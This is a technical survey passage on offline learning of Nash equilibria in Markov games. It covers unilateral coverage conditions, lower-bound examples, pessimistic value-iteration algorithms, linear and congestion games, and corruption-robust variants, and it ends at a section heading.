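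The setting is a finite-horizon, two-player zero-sum game. Let $d_h^{\mu,\nu}(s,a,b)$ be the probability that, when the players follow $\mu$ and $\nu$, step $h$ finds them in state $s$ choosing actions $a$ and $b$. Let $d_h^\rho$ be the same probability under the exploration policy $\rho$ that produced the log. The log covers $(\mu,\nu)$ if $d_h^\rho$ is positive wherever $d_h^{\mu,\nu}$ is. For an equilibrium $(\mu^*,\nu^*)$, Cui and Du compare three assumptions, each stronger than the one before:

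- Single-strategy concentration: the log covers $(\mu^*,\nu^*)$.
- Unilateral concentration: the log covers $(\mu^*,\nu)$ and $(\mu,\nu^*)$ for all policies $\mu$ and $\nu$.
- Uniform concentration: the log covers every state and joint action at every step.

In a one-step game with 100 actions per player and a pure equilibrium, these assumptions require data on 1, 199 and 10,000 cells of the payoff table, respectively. The 199 cells are the equilibrium's row and column. In a game with more steps, a deviation can lead to states that equilibrium play never visits, and unilateral concentration requires data on what happens there when the other player keeps to the equilibrium policy. It does not require data on states and actions that are reached only when both players deviate. Checking deterministic deviations is enough, because a randomized policy is a mixture of deterministic ones and reaches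 only states and actions that they reach.

The unilateral coefficient turns the middle condition into a number. For a given equilibrium, take the smallest $C$ with

$$d_h^{\pi}(s,a,b)\ \le\ C\,d_h^\rho(s,a,b)\qquad\text{for all }h,s,a,b\text{ and every }\pi\text{ of the form }(\mu^*,\nu)\text{ or }(\mu,\nu^*).$$

The coefficient $C^*$ is the lowest such value over all equilibria, so the log only needs to cover the deviations from one equilibrium. When $C^*$ is finite, some algorithms achieve a gap that shrinks like $\sqrt{C^*/n}$, up to other factors. The learner cannot compute $C^*$, because that would require knowing the equilibrium it is looking for. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) calls this circular and measures coverage from a known reference policy instead.

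### Two games with the same log

Cui and Du construct two one-step games to show that no weaker coverage condition is enough. The games' payoff matrices differ in a single entry, and each entry gives player 1's reward, which is also player 2's loss.

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| $a_2$ | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

We call these two games the low game and the high game, after their entries for $(a_2,b_1)$. The log never contains $(a_2,b_1)$, and it contains the other three joint actions equally often.

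In the low game, $b_1$ gives player 2 a smaller loss whatever player 1 does (0.25 against 0.5, and 0 against 0.75). Player 1's best response to $b_1$ is $a_1$, so $(a_1,b_1)$ is the only equilibrium. In the high game, $a_2$ is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does (1 against 0.25, and 0.75 against 0.5). Player 2's best response to $a_2$ is $b_2$, so $(a_2,b_2)$ is the only equilibrium. In both games, the log covers the equilibrium and one of the two pure deviations from it, and the missing entry is the other deviation.

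Suppose an algorithm outputs a policy pair in which player 1 plays $a_1$ with probability $p$ and player 2 plays $b_1$ with probability $q$. For any response by player 1 to player 2's policy, and any response by player 2 to player 1's policy, the duality gap is at least player 1's expected payoff under the first response minus player 1's expected payoff under the second.

In the low game, player 1 could respond with $a_1$ and earn $0.25q+0.5(1-q)=0.5-0.25q$. Player 2 could respond with $b_1$ and pay $0.25p$. Hence

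$$\mathrm{Gap}_{\text{low}}\ \ge\ 0.5-0.25(p+q).$$

In the high game, player 1 could respond with $a_2$ and earn $q+0.75(1-q)=0.75+0.25q$. Player 2 could respond with $b_2$ and pay $0.5p+0.75(1-p)=0.75-0.25p$. Hence

$$\mathrm{Gap}_{\text{high}}\ \ge\ 0.25(p+q).$$

The two bounds add up to 0.5 for every $p$ and $q$, so at least one of the gaps is 0.25 or more. The log has the same distribution in both games, so an algorithm cannot adapt its output to the game it is in. More data only repeats the same three numbers. If the algorithm randomizes, the argument applies to its expected gaps.

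| Output | Gap in the low game | Gap in the high game |
|---|---|---|
| $(a_1,b_1)$ | 0 | 0.75 |
| $(a_2,b_2)$ | 0.75 | 0 |
| $(a_1,b_2)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $(a_2,b_1)$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both players mix evenly | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The even mix shows that 0.25 is the best possible constant. If we measure the largest single gain instead of the sum of the gains, the same argument gives 0.125.

Pessimism does not help here. When choosing for player 1, a pessimistic learner assumes that the missing entry is 0 and picks $a_1$. When choosing for player 2, it assumes that the entry is 1 and picks $b_2$. The resulting pair $(a_1,b_2)$ has a gap of 0.5 in both games. Avoiding $(a_2,b_1)$ is not enough, because the value of that cell determines whether the other cells are equilibria.

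### What "necessary" means

The theorem covers every combination of game and log in which the log misses at most one deterministic deviation and all other density ratios are at most $2A+2B$, where $A$ and $B$ are the players' numbers of actions. No algorithm achieves a gap below 0.25 on all of them. A condition that allows one missing deviation includes both the low and the high game, so it cannot guarantee success. Cui and Du extend the example to more actions, longer games and turn-based games.

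In some games, the gap can still be bounded when a deviation is missing from the log. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the log contains only $(a_1,b_1)$, with reward 0.95, and $(a_1,b_2)$, with reward 1. Player 1's action $a_2$ never appears, so $C^*$ is infinite. Yet the gap of $(a_1,b_1)$ is at most 0.05, because player 2 would only raise player 1's reward by switching to $b_2$, and player 1's reward cannot exceed 1. Zhang and colleagues later proved a bound that can take advantage of such differences between games. Cui and Du point out that coverage conditions are only partially ordered, so there may be another minimal condition that is neither weaker nor stronger than theirs.

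Later papers tend to drop these qualifications. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* extends the condition to data that record human preferences instead of rewards, and calls unilateral coverage "necessary and sufficient to provide any meaningful guarantees". The example with 0.95 is a counterexample if this claim is read as applying to each individual game.

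### Five players with four actions each

In their strategy-wise paper, Cui and Du define the coefficient for any number of players and show that unilateral coverage is also sufficient in general-sum games. For a one-step game with joint policy $\pi$ it is

$$C(\pi)=\max_{i,\,\pi_i',\,\mathbf a}\ \frac{(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})(\mathbf a)}{\rho(\mathbf a)},$$

where $\rho(\mathbf a)$ is the share of joint action $\mathbf a$ in the logging distribution. Five players with four actions each have $4^5=1{,}024$ joint actions.

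| Equilibrium | Log uniform over all 1,024 joint actions | Log uniform over one pure equilibrium and its single deviations |
|---|---|---|
| That pure equilibrium | 1,024 | 16 |
| Every player mixes evenly | 4 | infinite |

If the equilibrium is pure and one player switches to another fixed action, the resulting joint action occurs with certainty. A uniform log gives that joint action a share of 1/1,024, so the coefficient is 1,024. But the coefficient depends on only 16 joint actions, the equilibrium and the $5\cdot3=15$ that result when one player changes action. Spreading the log evenly over these lowers the coefficient to 16. No log does better, because a coefficient of $C$ requires each of the 16 to have a share of at least $1/C$, and the shares cannot sum to more than one. Since the guarantees shrink like $\sqrt{C/n}$, the uniform log needs 64 times as much data for the same bound.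 With ten players, the coefficient would be 1,048,576 for the uniform log and 31 for the other.

If every player mixes evenly in equilibrium, the other four still do so when one deviates, so a joint action has probability at most $(1/4)^4=1/256$. The uniform log then gives a coefficient of $1{,}024/256=4$. The narrow log is useless here because it is missing 1,008 of the joint actions that occur in equilibrium. The best log therefore depends on the equilibrium, and someone who collects data before knowing the equilibrium cannot tell which log to choose.

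### Congestion games

A coefficient as low as 16 was possible only because each player had four actions. For a pure equilibrium, the coefficient cannot be smaller than the largest number of actions available to any player, and in some games that number is very large. *Offline congestion games* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues, 2022) studies games in which each player picks a set of facilities, such as the roads on a route, and each facility gives its users a reward that depends on how many players use it. With 20 facilities, a player can have over a million actions.

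How much the log must cover depends on what it records. If it records the reward from each facility separately, the learner can estimate each facility's reward from the number of players using it, regardless of which players they are. A single deviation from a pure equilibrium changes that number by at most one, so the log needs to include each facility with its equilibrium number of users, with one more, and with one fewer. With a suitable log, the corresponding coefficient is at most 3, regardless of the number of actions.

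Leaving out one of these user counts is enough to make learning impossible. The proof uses five players who each choose whether to use a single facility. The log covers one, three and four users, and each user always receives 1. In the first version of the game, each user receives −1 when there are two users and 1 when there are five. In the second version, these two rewards are swapped. Four users is the only pure equilibrium in the second version, where a fifth user would receive −1. In the first version, the player left out would gain 1 by joining the other four. So for every pure joint action, some player could gain 1 by deviating in at least one version.

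Jiang and colleagues conclude that every output has a gap of at least 1/2 in one of the versions. That holds on average for an algorithm that outputs pure joint actions, but independent mixing gives a smaller gap. If each player uses the facility with probability 0.87, no player can gain more than about 0.13 by deviating in either version. The impossibility result still holds with a smaller constant, because the two versions share no equilibrium.

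Suppose next that the log records only each player's total. With two players and two facilities, it might show that a player who uses both facilities alone gets 2, and that when both players use both, each gets −1/2. Every facility then appears with one user and with two, as required. Say that a lone user gets 1 from each facility. The −1/2 could still consist of 1/2 from the first facility and −1 from the second, or of −1/4 from each. In the first case, both players should always use the first facility. In the second case, each player loses 1/4 when both use it, so one of them should leave. Again no policy is an equilibrium in both cases.

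The remedy is to require a log varied enough for linear regression to separate the facilities. Regression on the log must estimate the reward of every unilateral deviation about as accurately as a fixed fraction of $n$ plays of that deviation would. This requires far fewer distinct joint actions than covering every deviation. If players may choose any set of facilities, it is enough to log the joint actions in which one player adds or drops one facility. With five players and 20 facilities, there are 100 of these, compared with more than five million unilateral deviations.

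If the log records only the sum of all players' rewards, Jiang and colleagues need a stronger version of that condition. Suppose one player uses both facilities, the other uses only the first, and the total is 0. The first facility could give each user 1/2 and the second −1, or the first could give each user −1/2 and the second 1. Cohen (2026), in *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions*, finds a similar pattern when people form teams. If the log records how much each member benefits from each other member, it needs to cover only the team sizes that a deviation could produce. If it records only each person's total, covering those sizes is not enough.

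### Expert play without rewards

A log may also contain no rewards at all, only the actions of experts who play an equilibrium. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, analyze behavior cloning, which copies the experts' action frequencies in each state and plays uniformly in states that are not in the log. For a discounted zero-sum game with $N$ logged episodes, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

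$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)\ \le\ \frac{8\,\mathcal C(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|\,A_{\max}\ln^2(2|\mathcal S|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions. To compute the coefficient $\mathcal C(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)$, let one player switch to a best response to the learned policy while the other keeps playing like the expert, and ask how much more often play visits some state than it does in the log. Only states count, not joint actions. The learner has no rewards to estimate and just needs to know how the expert would act wherever a deviating opponent might lead.

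Experts in equilibrium have no reason to visit many of those states. Freihaut and colleagues construct a game in which the coefficient is infinite at the experts' own policies and every algorithm learns a policy with a gap of at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, even when given the transition rule and unlimited data. In single-agent imitation, copying the expert works well because no opponent can steer play into unfamiliar states.

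A finite coefficient at the experts' policies is not enough either. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with three states. In the first state, player 2 chooses between a state worth 0 and a small matrix game worth 1 to player 1. Player 2 wants the reward low, so an expert player 2 never chooses the matrix game, and going there is not a best response to an expert player 1. The coefficient at the experts' policies therefore does not depend on that state and stays finite. But the log has no data on how player 1 should play the matrix game, so a learner has to guess, and player 2 can profit from going there.

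The right measure, $\mathcal C_{\max}$, accounts for best responses to every policy the learner might output, not just to the equilibrium. The paper proves that any algorithm needs on the order of $\mathcal C_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ samples in the worst case. Freihaut and colleagues had already shown in their earlier paper that behavior cloning needs at most on the order of $\mathcal C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$, apart from factors for the size of the game. Cui and Du's condition already includes such deviations because it requires the data to cover all unilateral deviations, even those that would do poorly against an equilibrium player.

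### Public and private information

In *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games Under Unilateral Coverage*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study one-step zero-sum games in which each player sees a public context and a private type, much as bidders in an auction know their own valuations but not each other's. They define the unilateral coefficient as before, except that each player's policy may depend only on what that player sees. They compare this coefficient with that of the same game when both players see everything.

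In the paper's example, each player has one of $K\ge3$ equally likely types and may either play safe or guess the opponent's type. Playing safe scores 1, a correct guess scores 2 and a wrong guess scores 0. Player 1's reward is half the difference between the scores. When types are private, a guess scores $2/K$ on average, which is less than 1, so both players play safe in equilibrium. If they can see each other's types, both guess correctly.

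Suppose the log contains the safe action half the time and each guess with probability $1/(2K)$. With private types, the equilibrium player's safe action contributes a ratio of 2, and a deviator who picks the rarest action contributes $2K$, so the coefficient is $4K$. With visible types, both factors are $2K$, so the coefficient is $4K^2$. For $K=10$, the coefficients are 40 and 400. Private information can also make the data requirement harder to meet. If $K$ is still 10 but the log contains the safe action with probability 1/101 and each guess with probability 10/101, the coefficient is 10,201 with private types and about 1,020 with visible ones.

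The difference comes entirely from the change of equilibrium. Liu and colleagues prove that for any fixed reference policy, the coefficient is the same whether or not the deviator sees the opponent's type. This is because the coefficient is a maximum over single combinations of types and actions, and a deviator can reach the worst one just by playing the right action at its own type. These results assume that the log records both players' private types. A platform that runs auctions might have such records, but a bidder with only their own history would not.

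## Confidence bounds for each state and joint action (2022)

Unilateral coverage is the weakest condition of its kind, and it is enough to find an approximate equilibrium. Cui and Du prove this for two-player zero-sum games with the algorithm Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration (PNVI). PNVI adapts pessimism from single-agent learning by giving each player a separate, cautious estimate of the payoffs.

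### Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration

The input is a log of $n$ episodes with $H$ steps each, from a game with $S$ states in which the players have $A$ and $B$ actions. Rewards are deterministic and lie between 0 and 1. PNVI first splits the episodes at random into $H$ equal groups and uses group $h$ only for step $h$. In that group, it counts the number of times $N_h(s,a,b)$ that each combination $(s,a,b)$ of state and joint action occurs at step $h$. It then estimates the transition rule $\hat P_h$ from the frequencies of the logged next states and sets $\hat r_h$ to the logged reward. A combination that never occurs gets a reward of 0 and a uniformly random next state.

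Each combination also gets a bonus that depends on its count:

$$b_h(s,a,b)=4H\sqrt{\frac{\iota}{\max\{N_h(s,a,b),1\}}},\qquad \iota=\ln\frac{HSAB}{\delta}.$$

With 10 steps, 20 states, four actions per player and $\delta=0.05$, this is about $133/\sqrt{N_h}$. A combination needs 178 visits before its bonus drops below 10, the largest possible total reward.

PNVI then works backwards from the last step, starting with $\underline V_{H+1}=\overline V_{H+1}=0$. At each step it computes a lower and an upper estimate for every combination:

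$$\underline Q_h=\max\big\{\hat r_h+\hat P_h\underline V_{h+1}-b_h,\ 0\big\},\qquad \overline Q_h=\min\big\{\hat r_h+\hat P_h\overline V_{h+1}+b_h,\ H-h+1\big\}.$$

Here $\hat P_hV$ is the average of $V$ over the estimated next-state distribution. In a fixed state $s$, the lower estimates form the payoff table of a one-step zero-sum game, with $A$ rows and $B$ columns. Linear programming finds its equilibrium $(\hat\mu_h,\nu'_h)$ efficiently, and the equilibrium's value becomes $\underline V_h(s)$. The upper estimates form another table, with equilibrium $(\mu'_h,\hat\nu_h)$ and value $\overline V_h(s)$. PNVI returns $(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)$, which is player 1's policy from the lower tables and player 2's policy from the upper tables. It discards $\nu'$ and $\mu'$, but the proof uses both.

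Player 2 uses the upper estimates because the reward is player 2's loss. Player 2 wants the total reward to be low, so the cautious assumption about an uncertain payoff is that it is high. If player 2 used the lower estimates instead, an action missing from the log would appear to give no reward, so player 2 would choose it.

The low game from the previous section shows the effect. Its only equilibrium is $(a_1,b_1)$, so unilateral coverage requires every cell except $(a_2,b_2)$. Suppose the log contains exactly those three cells, the estimates are correct, and each logged cell has a bonus of 0.1. The lower and upper estimates are then as follows.

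| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| $a_2$ | 0 to 0.10 | 0 to 1 |

The lower table has the equilibrium $(a_1,b_1)$ with value 0.15, and the upper table has the same equilibrium with value 0.35. PNVI therefore returns the true equilibrium despite the missing cell. If $(a_2,b_1)$ is missing instead, its range is 0 to 1, and the range of $(a_2,b_2)$ is 0.65 to 0.85. The lower table's equilibrium is still $(a_1,b_1)$, with value 0.15, but the upper table's is now $(a_2,b_2)$, with value 0.85. PNVI then returns $(a_1,b_2)$, the pair from the previous section with a gap of 0.5.

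### Why it works

The proof starts by showing that $\underline V_h(s)\le V_h^{\hat\mu,*}(s)$ for all states and steps, with high probability. In words, the lower value never exceeds what $\hat\mu$ earns against a best response. Because $\underline V_{h+1}$ comes from other episodes than $\hat P_h$, Hoeffding's inequality applies, and the bonus exceeds the estimation error everywhere at once. If the claim holds at step $h+1$, then $\underline Q_h$ is at most the true value of taking $(a,b)$ and then facing a best response to $\hat\mu$. In the lower table, $\nu'$ is player 2's best reply to $\hat\mu$, so any other reply gives player 1 at least $\underline V_h(s)$. This includes the reply that is best in the real game, which proves the claim for step $h$. The mirrored argument gives $\overline V_h(s)\ge V_h^{*,\hat\nu}(s)$. Subtracting the two bounds at the initial state yields

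$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)\ \le\ \overline V_1(s_1)-\underline V_1(s_1).$$

The right side is a gap certificate because the learner can compute it, and it requires no coverage assumption. In the example, it is 0.20 for the log with unilateral coverage and 0.70 for the other log.

The certificate could be large, however. To show in advance that the gap is small, Cui and Du bound how far $\hat\mu$ falls short of the equilibrium value $V_1^*$:

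$$V_1^*(s_1)-V_1^{\hat\mu,*}(s_1)\ \le\ V_1^{\mu^*,\nu'}(s_1)-\underline V_1(s_1)\ \le\ 2\,\mathbb E_{\mu^*,\nu'}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H b_h(s_h,a_h,b_h)\Big].$$

The first inequality holds because the equilibrium policy $\mu^*$ earns at least $V_1^*$ against any opponent, including $\nu'$. The second holds because $\hat\mu$ is the best reply to $\nu'$ in the lower table, so replacing it with $\mu^*$ there cannot increase the value. Both sides then average over the same pair $(\mu^*,\nu')$ and differ by at most two bonuses per step, as in the single-agent argument.

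What remains is to bound this sum using coverage. The pair $(\mu^*,\nu')$ is a unilateral deviation from the equilibrium, so a combination that it reaches with probability $d$ has a probability of at least $d/C^*$ in the log, where $C^*$ is the unilateral coefficient. Its count is then at least of order $nd/(C^*H)$, up to logarithms, since each group has $n/H$ episodes. Its contribution to the expected bonus is $d$ times the bonus, which is of order $\sqrt{C^*H^3d/n}$. There are $HSAB$ combinations of step, state and joint action, and their probabilities add up to $H$. The sum of $\sqrt d$ is largest when these probabilities are all equal, and it is then $H\sqrt{SAB}$. Adding the same bound for player 2 gives

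$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)\ \lesssim\ \sqrt{\frac{C^*SABH^5}{n}}.$$

The proof also shows why the log must cover every deviation by player 2. The policy $\nu'$ depends on the data, so no one can know in advance which deviation will matter.

The full theorem has a constant of 64 for each player and an additional factor of $\iota$. With the numbers above and $C^*=10$, the guarantee becomes tighter than the trivial bound of 10 only after about 6.4 trillion episodes.

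### Using the variance

Two sources of waste account for a factor of $H^2$ under the root. The first bonus treats the next state's value as if it could range from 0 to $H$ at every step, which allows for a variance of order $H^2$ each time. For the true values, the variances along an episode add up to at most $H^2$ in total. Cui and Du's second algorithm therefore uses a bonus based on Bernstein's inequality, which takes the estimated variance into account:

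$$c\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P}(V)\,\iota}{N}}+\frac{H\iota}{N}\right).$$

Splitting the log into $H$ groups is also wasteful. The second algorithm runs PNVI on a third of the log to get reference values. It then splits the expected next value into the expected reference value and the expected difference from it. Because the reference values come from separate data, the algorithm can use all of another third of the log to estimate the expected reference value at every step. Only the difference has to be estimated from data divided by step, and it is small if the reference values are accurate. The algorithm keeps its lower estimate from falling below the lower reference value and its upper estimate from rising above the upper one, so its bounds are at least as tight as the reference bounds.

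One complication is that the variance in the bonus belongs to the estimated values, not to the true ones. How much the two variances differ depends on the error $x$ that the proof is trying to bound. With $a=\sqrt{C^*SABH^3/n}$, the argument arrives at $x\lesssim a+a\sqrt x$, apart from logarithms. If $a$ is below 1, this forces $x$ to be of order $a$, so

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)\ \lesssim\ \sqrt{\frac{C^*SABH^3}{n}}\qquad\text{once } n\ge C^*SABH^4.$$

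When episodes last ten steps, the improved rate gives the same bound with about a hundredth as many episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. At the minimum sample size the theorem requires, called the burn-in cost, the bound is already about $1/\sqrt H$, so the theorem does not cover smaller logs that might suffice for a rougher solution.

The second algorithm is minimax optimal without changes in two cases, meaning that no algorithm has a better worst-case rate, up to logarithms. The first case is uniform coverage, where every combination has probability at least $d_{\min}$ in the log at each step. The gap is then of order $\sqrt{H^3/(nd_{\min})}$ once $n\ge H^4/d_{\min}$. The second is turn-based games, where player 2 sees player 1's action before choosing. These games always have a deterministic equilibrium, so the proof has to count only one joint action per state, and the rate becomes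 $\sqrt{C^*SH^3/n}$ once $n\ge C^*SH^4$. Both rates match lower bounds for a single decision-maker, which apply to games because one player may have only one action. The lower bound for simultaneous moves is also $\sqrt{C^*SH^3/n}$, and Cui and Du leave open whether the additional factor of $AB$ in the algorithm's rate is necessary.

### From joint actions to individual actions

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that most of that factor is unnecessary. The key change to the proof is to replace the opponent $\nu'$, who may randomize over all $B$ actions, with a deterministic policy $\nu_0$ that in each state picks an action minimizing the pessimistic value against $\mu^*$. This is enough because the lower value is the best that player 1 can secure in the lower table, so it is at least what $\mu^*$ secures there. Against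 a deterministic opponent, only $A$ joint actions per state can have positive probability, or $B$ in the corresponding argument for player 2. The same substitution works in the proof for the basic version of PNVI, where the factor of $AB$ came from the analysis and not from the algorithm.

Yan and colleagues study discounted games and assume $N$ independent transitions instead of episodes. Their algorithm finds a policy pair with a duality gap of at most $\varepsilon$ when $N$ is, up to logarithms, at least of order

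$$\frac{C^*_{\text{clipped}}\,S(A+B)}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}.$$

Replacing $AB$ with $A+B$ reduces this term by a factor between $\min\{A,B\}/2$ and $\min\{A,B\}$. With ten actions each, $AB=100$ becomes $A+B=20$. The result holds for every $\varepsilon$ up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so there is no burn-in requirement.

The algorithm is also simpler. It uses the whole log to estimate one transition rule and applies the pessimistic and optimistic updates repeatedly, solving the one-step games after each round. Each round shrinks the distance to the final answer by a factor of $\gamma$. With a million transitions and $\gamma=0.9$, 153 rounds bring the remaining error below one millionth. The proof is harder, because the values now depend on the same data as the transition estimates. Yan and colleagues handle this with a leave-one-out argument, which compares the values with nearly identical ones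 that do not depend on the transitions in question.

The clipped coefficient $C^*_{\text{clipped}}$ is a weaker coverage requirement than $C^*$. It is the smallest $C$ with

$$\min\Big\{d^\pi(s,a,b),\ \frac1{S(A+B)}\Big\}\ \le\ C\,d_D(s,a,b)$$

for all states, all joint actions and every unilateral deviation $\pi$ from the equilibrium. Without the minimum this would be $C^*$. Clipping means that a combination which play visits very often does not need a proportionally large share of the log. A share of $1/(C\,S(A+B))$ already makes the estimation error there small enough for the bound, even if play spends all its time on that one combination.

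For example, suppose a repeated game has one state, four actions per player and a pure equilibrium, and the log is spread evenly over the equilibrium and the six joint actions in which one player deviates from it. Each deviation can put all its weight on one joint action that makes up $1/7$ of the log, so $C^*=7$. Clipping reduces the weight from 1 to $1/8$, which reduces the coefficient from 7 to $7/8$. The product $C\,S(A+B)$ in the sample size then falls from 56 to 7.

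Yan and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors when $C^*_{\text{clipped}}\ge 2AB/(S(A+B))$ and $\varepsilon$ is below a limit of order $1/((1-\gamma)\log(A+B))$. In their strategy-wise paper, Cui and Du independently reduced $AB$ to $A+B$ using bonuses for whole strategies, though with a slightly worse dependence on the horizon. Later work uses variance-based penalties for related problems. For example, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Tabular Self-Play for Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use one for zero-sum games in which the policies must also work when the environment is uncertain.

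These refinements are less useful for certificates. The basic version of PNVI has an explicit constant of 4 in its bonus, so one can compute the difference between its upper and lower values and rely on it. The theorems for the two variance-based algorithms only call for a "sufficiently large" constant, so anyone who needs a numerical bound for a particular dataset would first have to derive a valid constant from the proofs.

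### Linear games and relative uncertainty

Counting visits is hopeless when there are so many states that most never appear in the log twice. Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*, therefore consider linear Markov games, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known feature vector $\phi(s,a,b)$ with $d$ entries. Their algorithm, PMVI, has the same structure as PNVI, with a lower and an upper game at each step. Instead of estimating a transition rule, it fits the logged reward plus the next value by regularized linear regression. The bonus is

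$$\Gamma_h(s,a,b)=\beta\sqrt{\phi^{\mathsf T}\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi},\qquad \Lambda_h=I+\sum_{\tau=1}^n\phi_h^\tau(\phi_h^\tau)^{\mathsf T},$$

where $\phi_h^\tau$ is the feature vector at step $h$ of episode $\tau$. This bonus is called elliptical because the feature vectors with a given bonus form an ellipsoid, which is long in the directions that the log covers well. If every combination has its own feature, the root is simply $1/\sqrt{1+N_h}$. Otherwise, a combination can have a small bonus even if it never occurs. Suppose the log contains the feature vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ 99 times each. Then $\Lambda_h$ is 100 times the identity matrix, and an unseen joint action with features $(0.6,0.8)$ has a bonus of $0.1\beta$, the same as the logged ones.

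The coverage measure that goes with it is relative uncertainty. For an equilibrium $(\mu^*,\nu^*)$ it is

$$\mathrm{RU}=\max\Big\{\sup_\nu\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{\mu^*,\nu}\sqrt{\phi_h^{\mathsf T}\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi_h},\ \ \sup_\mu\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{\mu,\nu^*}\sqrt{\phi_h^{\mathsf T}\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi_h}\Big\},$$

and if there are several equilibria, the one with the lowest value counts. This is the linear counterpart of unilateral coverage, since the expectations range over the deviations that $C^*$ covers. Zhong and colleagues prove that the gap is at most $4\beta\,\mathrm{RU}$. In their example, a one-step game with three actions per player and the equilibrium $(a_2,b_2)$, $\mathrm{RU}=1/\sqrt{1+n_*}$, where $n_*$ is the lowest count among the five cells in the equilibrium's row and column. If 900 plays are spread evenly over all nine cells, $n_*=100$ and RU is about 0.1. The 400 plays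 in the other four cells contribute nothing, but they do no harm either.

Relative uncertainty depends on the dataset through $\Lambda_h$ instead of on an unknown logging distribution. But like $C^*$, it also depends on the unknown equilibrium, so the learner cannot compute it. The gap shrinks like $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt n$ if the log's coverage of the deviations is proportional to the log's size, and like $dH^2/\sqrt n$ if the log covers every feature direction well.

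For every algorithm, there are a linear game and a dataset for which the expected gap is at least a constant times RU. So only the factor $\beta$, which is of order $dH$ up to logarithms, might be avoidable with a better method. It contains $d$ because PMVI uses the same episodes at every step, so the bonus has to hold for all value functions the next step might produce. With a separate feature for each combination of state and joint action, $d=SAB$, and Cui and Du note that the resulting bound is worse than theirs.

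### Corrupted data

The guarantee for PMVI holds for almost any way of choosing the logged actions, even an adversarial one, as long as rewards and next states follow the rules of the game. *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) drops this condition and lets an attacker inspect the log and replace a fraction $\epsilon$ of the tuples with arbitrary ones. No algorithm can then guarantee a gap below the order of $Hd\epsilon$, however long the log is. The factor $d$ is plausible because, if $d$ features share the log equally, an attacker who controls a fraction $1/d$ of it can replace all the data on one of them.

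Nika and colleagues replace the regression in PMVI with versions that tolerate outliers. Their bounds on the gap have one part that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and another that does not shrink with more data. The table shows the second part, with coverage constants at their typical size and without logarithms.

| Coverage | What the attacker may change | Part due to corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, after the attack | Everything | $H^2d\,\epsilon$ |
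| Unilateral, after the attack | Rewards and next states | $H^2d\,\epsilon$ |
| Unilateral, before the attack only | Everything | $H^2d^{3/2}\sqrt\epsilon$ |
| Same, with no feature vector close to zero | Everything | $H^2d^3\epsilon$ |

If the corrupted fraction $\epsilon$ falls from 1% to 0.01%, a term linear in $\epsilon$ shrinks a hundredfold, but a term proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$ shrinks only tenfold. The square root appears when the attacker can also destroy coverage, for instance by overwriting the few tuples that record an important deviation. To allow for this, the bonus includes a term proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon n}$ times the elliptical norm of the features. Under unilateral coverage that norm is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so $n$ cancels and $\sqrt\epsilon$ remains. The bound in the last row of the table uses a different bonus and is linear in $\epsilon$ again, but it has a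 factor of $d^3$, so it helps only if $\epsilon$ is below about $1/d^3$, or 0.1% for ten features.

Without uniform coverage, the learner also has to know $\epsilon$ or an upper bound on it. Nika and colleagues show that for any algorithm whose gap vanishes on clean data, there are two linear games such that, for every $\epsilon$ up to 1/2, the algorithm has a gap of at least 1/2 on one of them with probability at least 1/4. They derive this from the single-agent theory by giving player 2 only one action. In practice the learner doesn't know how much of a log is corrupt, so the bounds in the last three rows are only as trustworthy as the assumed $\epsilon$.

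*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* extends the analysis to general-sum games with any number of players and to logs that contain preferences instead of rewards. Each log entry contains two episodes and a label for each player showing which episode that player prefers. The learner must infer the rewards from these labels, so the log must cover differences between episodes as well as single steps. Under uniform coverage of the clean data, the part of the gap due to corruption is of order $\epsilon^{1-o(1)}$, which is almost linear in $\epsilon$. The full bound also has a factor of $e^H$, about 22,000 for ten steps, so it is only informative for short games or extremely small $\epsilon$.

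Under unilateral coverage, the dependence on $\epsilon$ is again $\sqrt\epsilon$. Both algorithms have to go through all product policies, which is intractable. For coarse correlated equilibria, the paper gives a version that runs in quasi-polynomial time and keeps the $\sqrt\epsilon$ dependence. The known lower bounds are only linear in $\epsilon$ and hold under uniform coverage, so it is open whether weaker coverage makes the square root unavoidable.

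## Confidence bounds for whole strategies, and a computable bound on the gap (2022)

PNVI and PMVI compute a bonus for each joint action and then average them over the joint actions a policy mixes. In their strategy-wise paper ("strategy" is their word for policy), Cui and Du bound the error of the average directly, which gives tighter bounds for policies that randomize over many joint actions. This approach also led to the first guarantee for offline general-sum games with any number of players, and to a computable bound on the gap of any product policy.

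### Bounding an average directly

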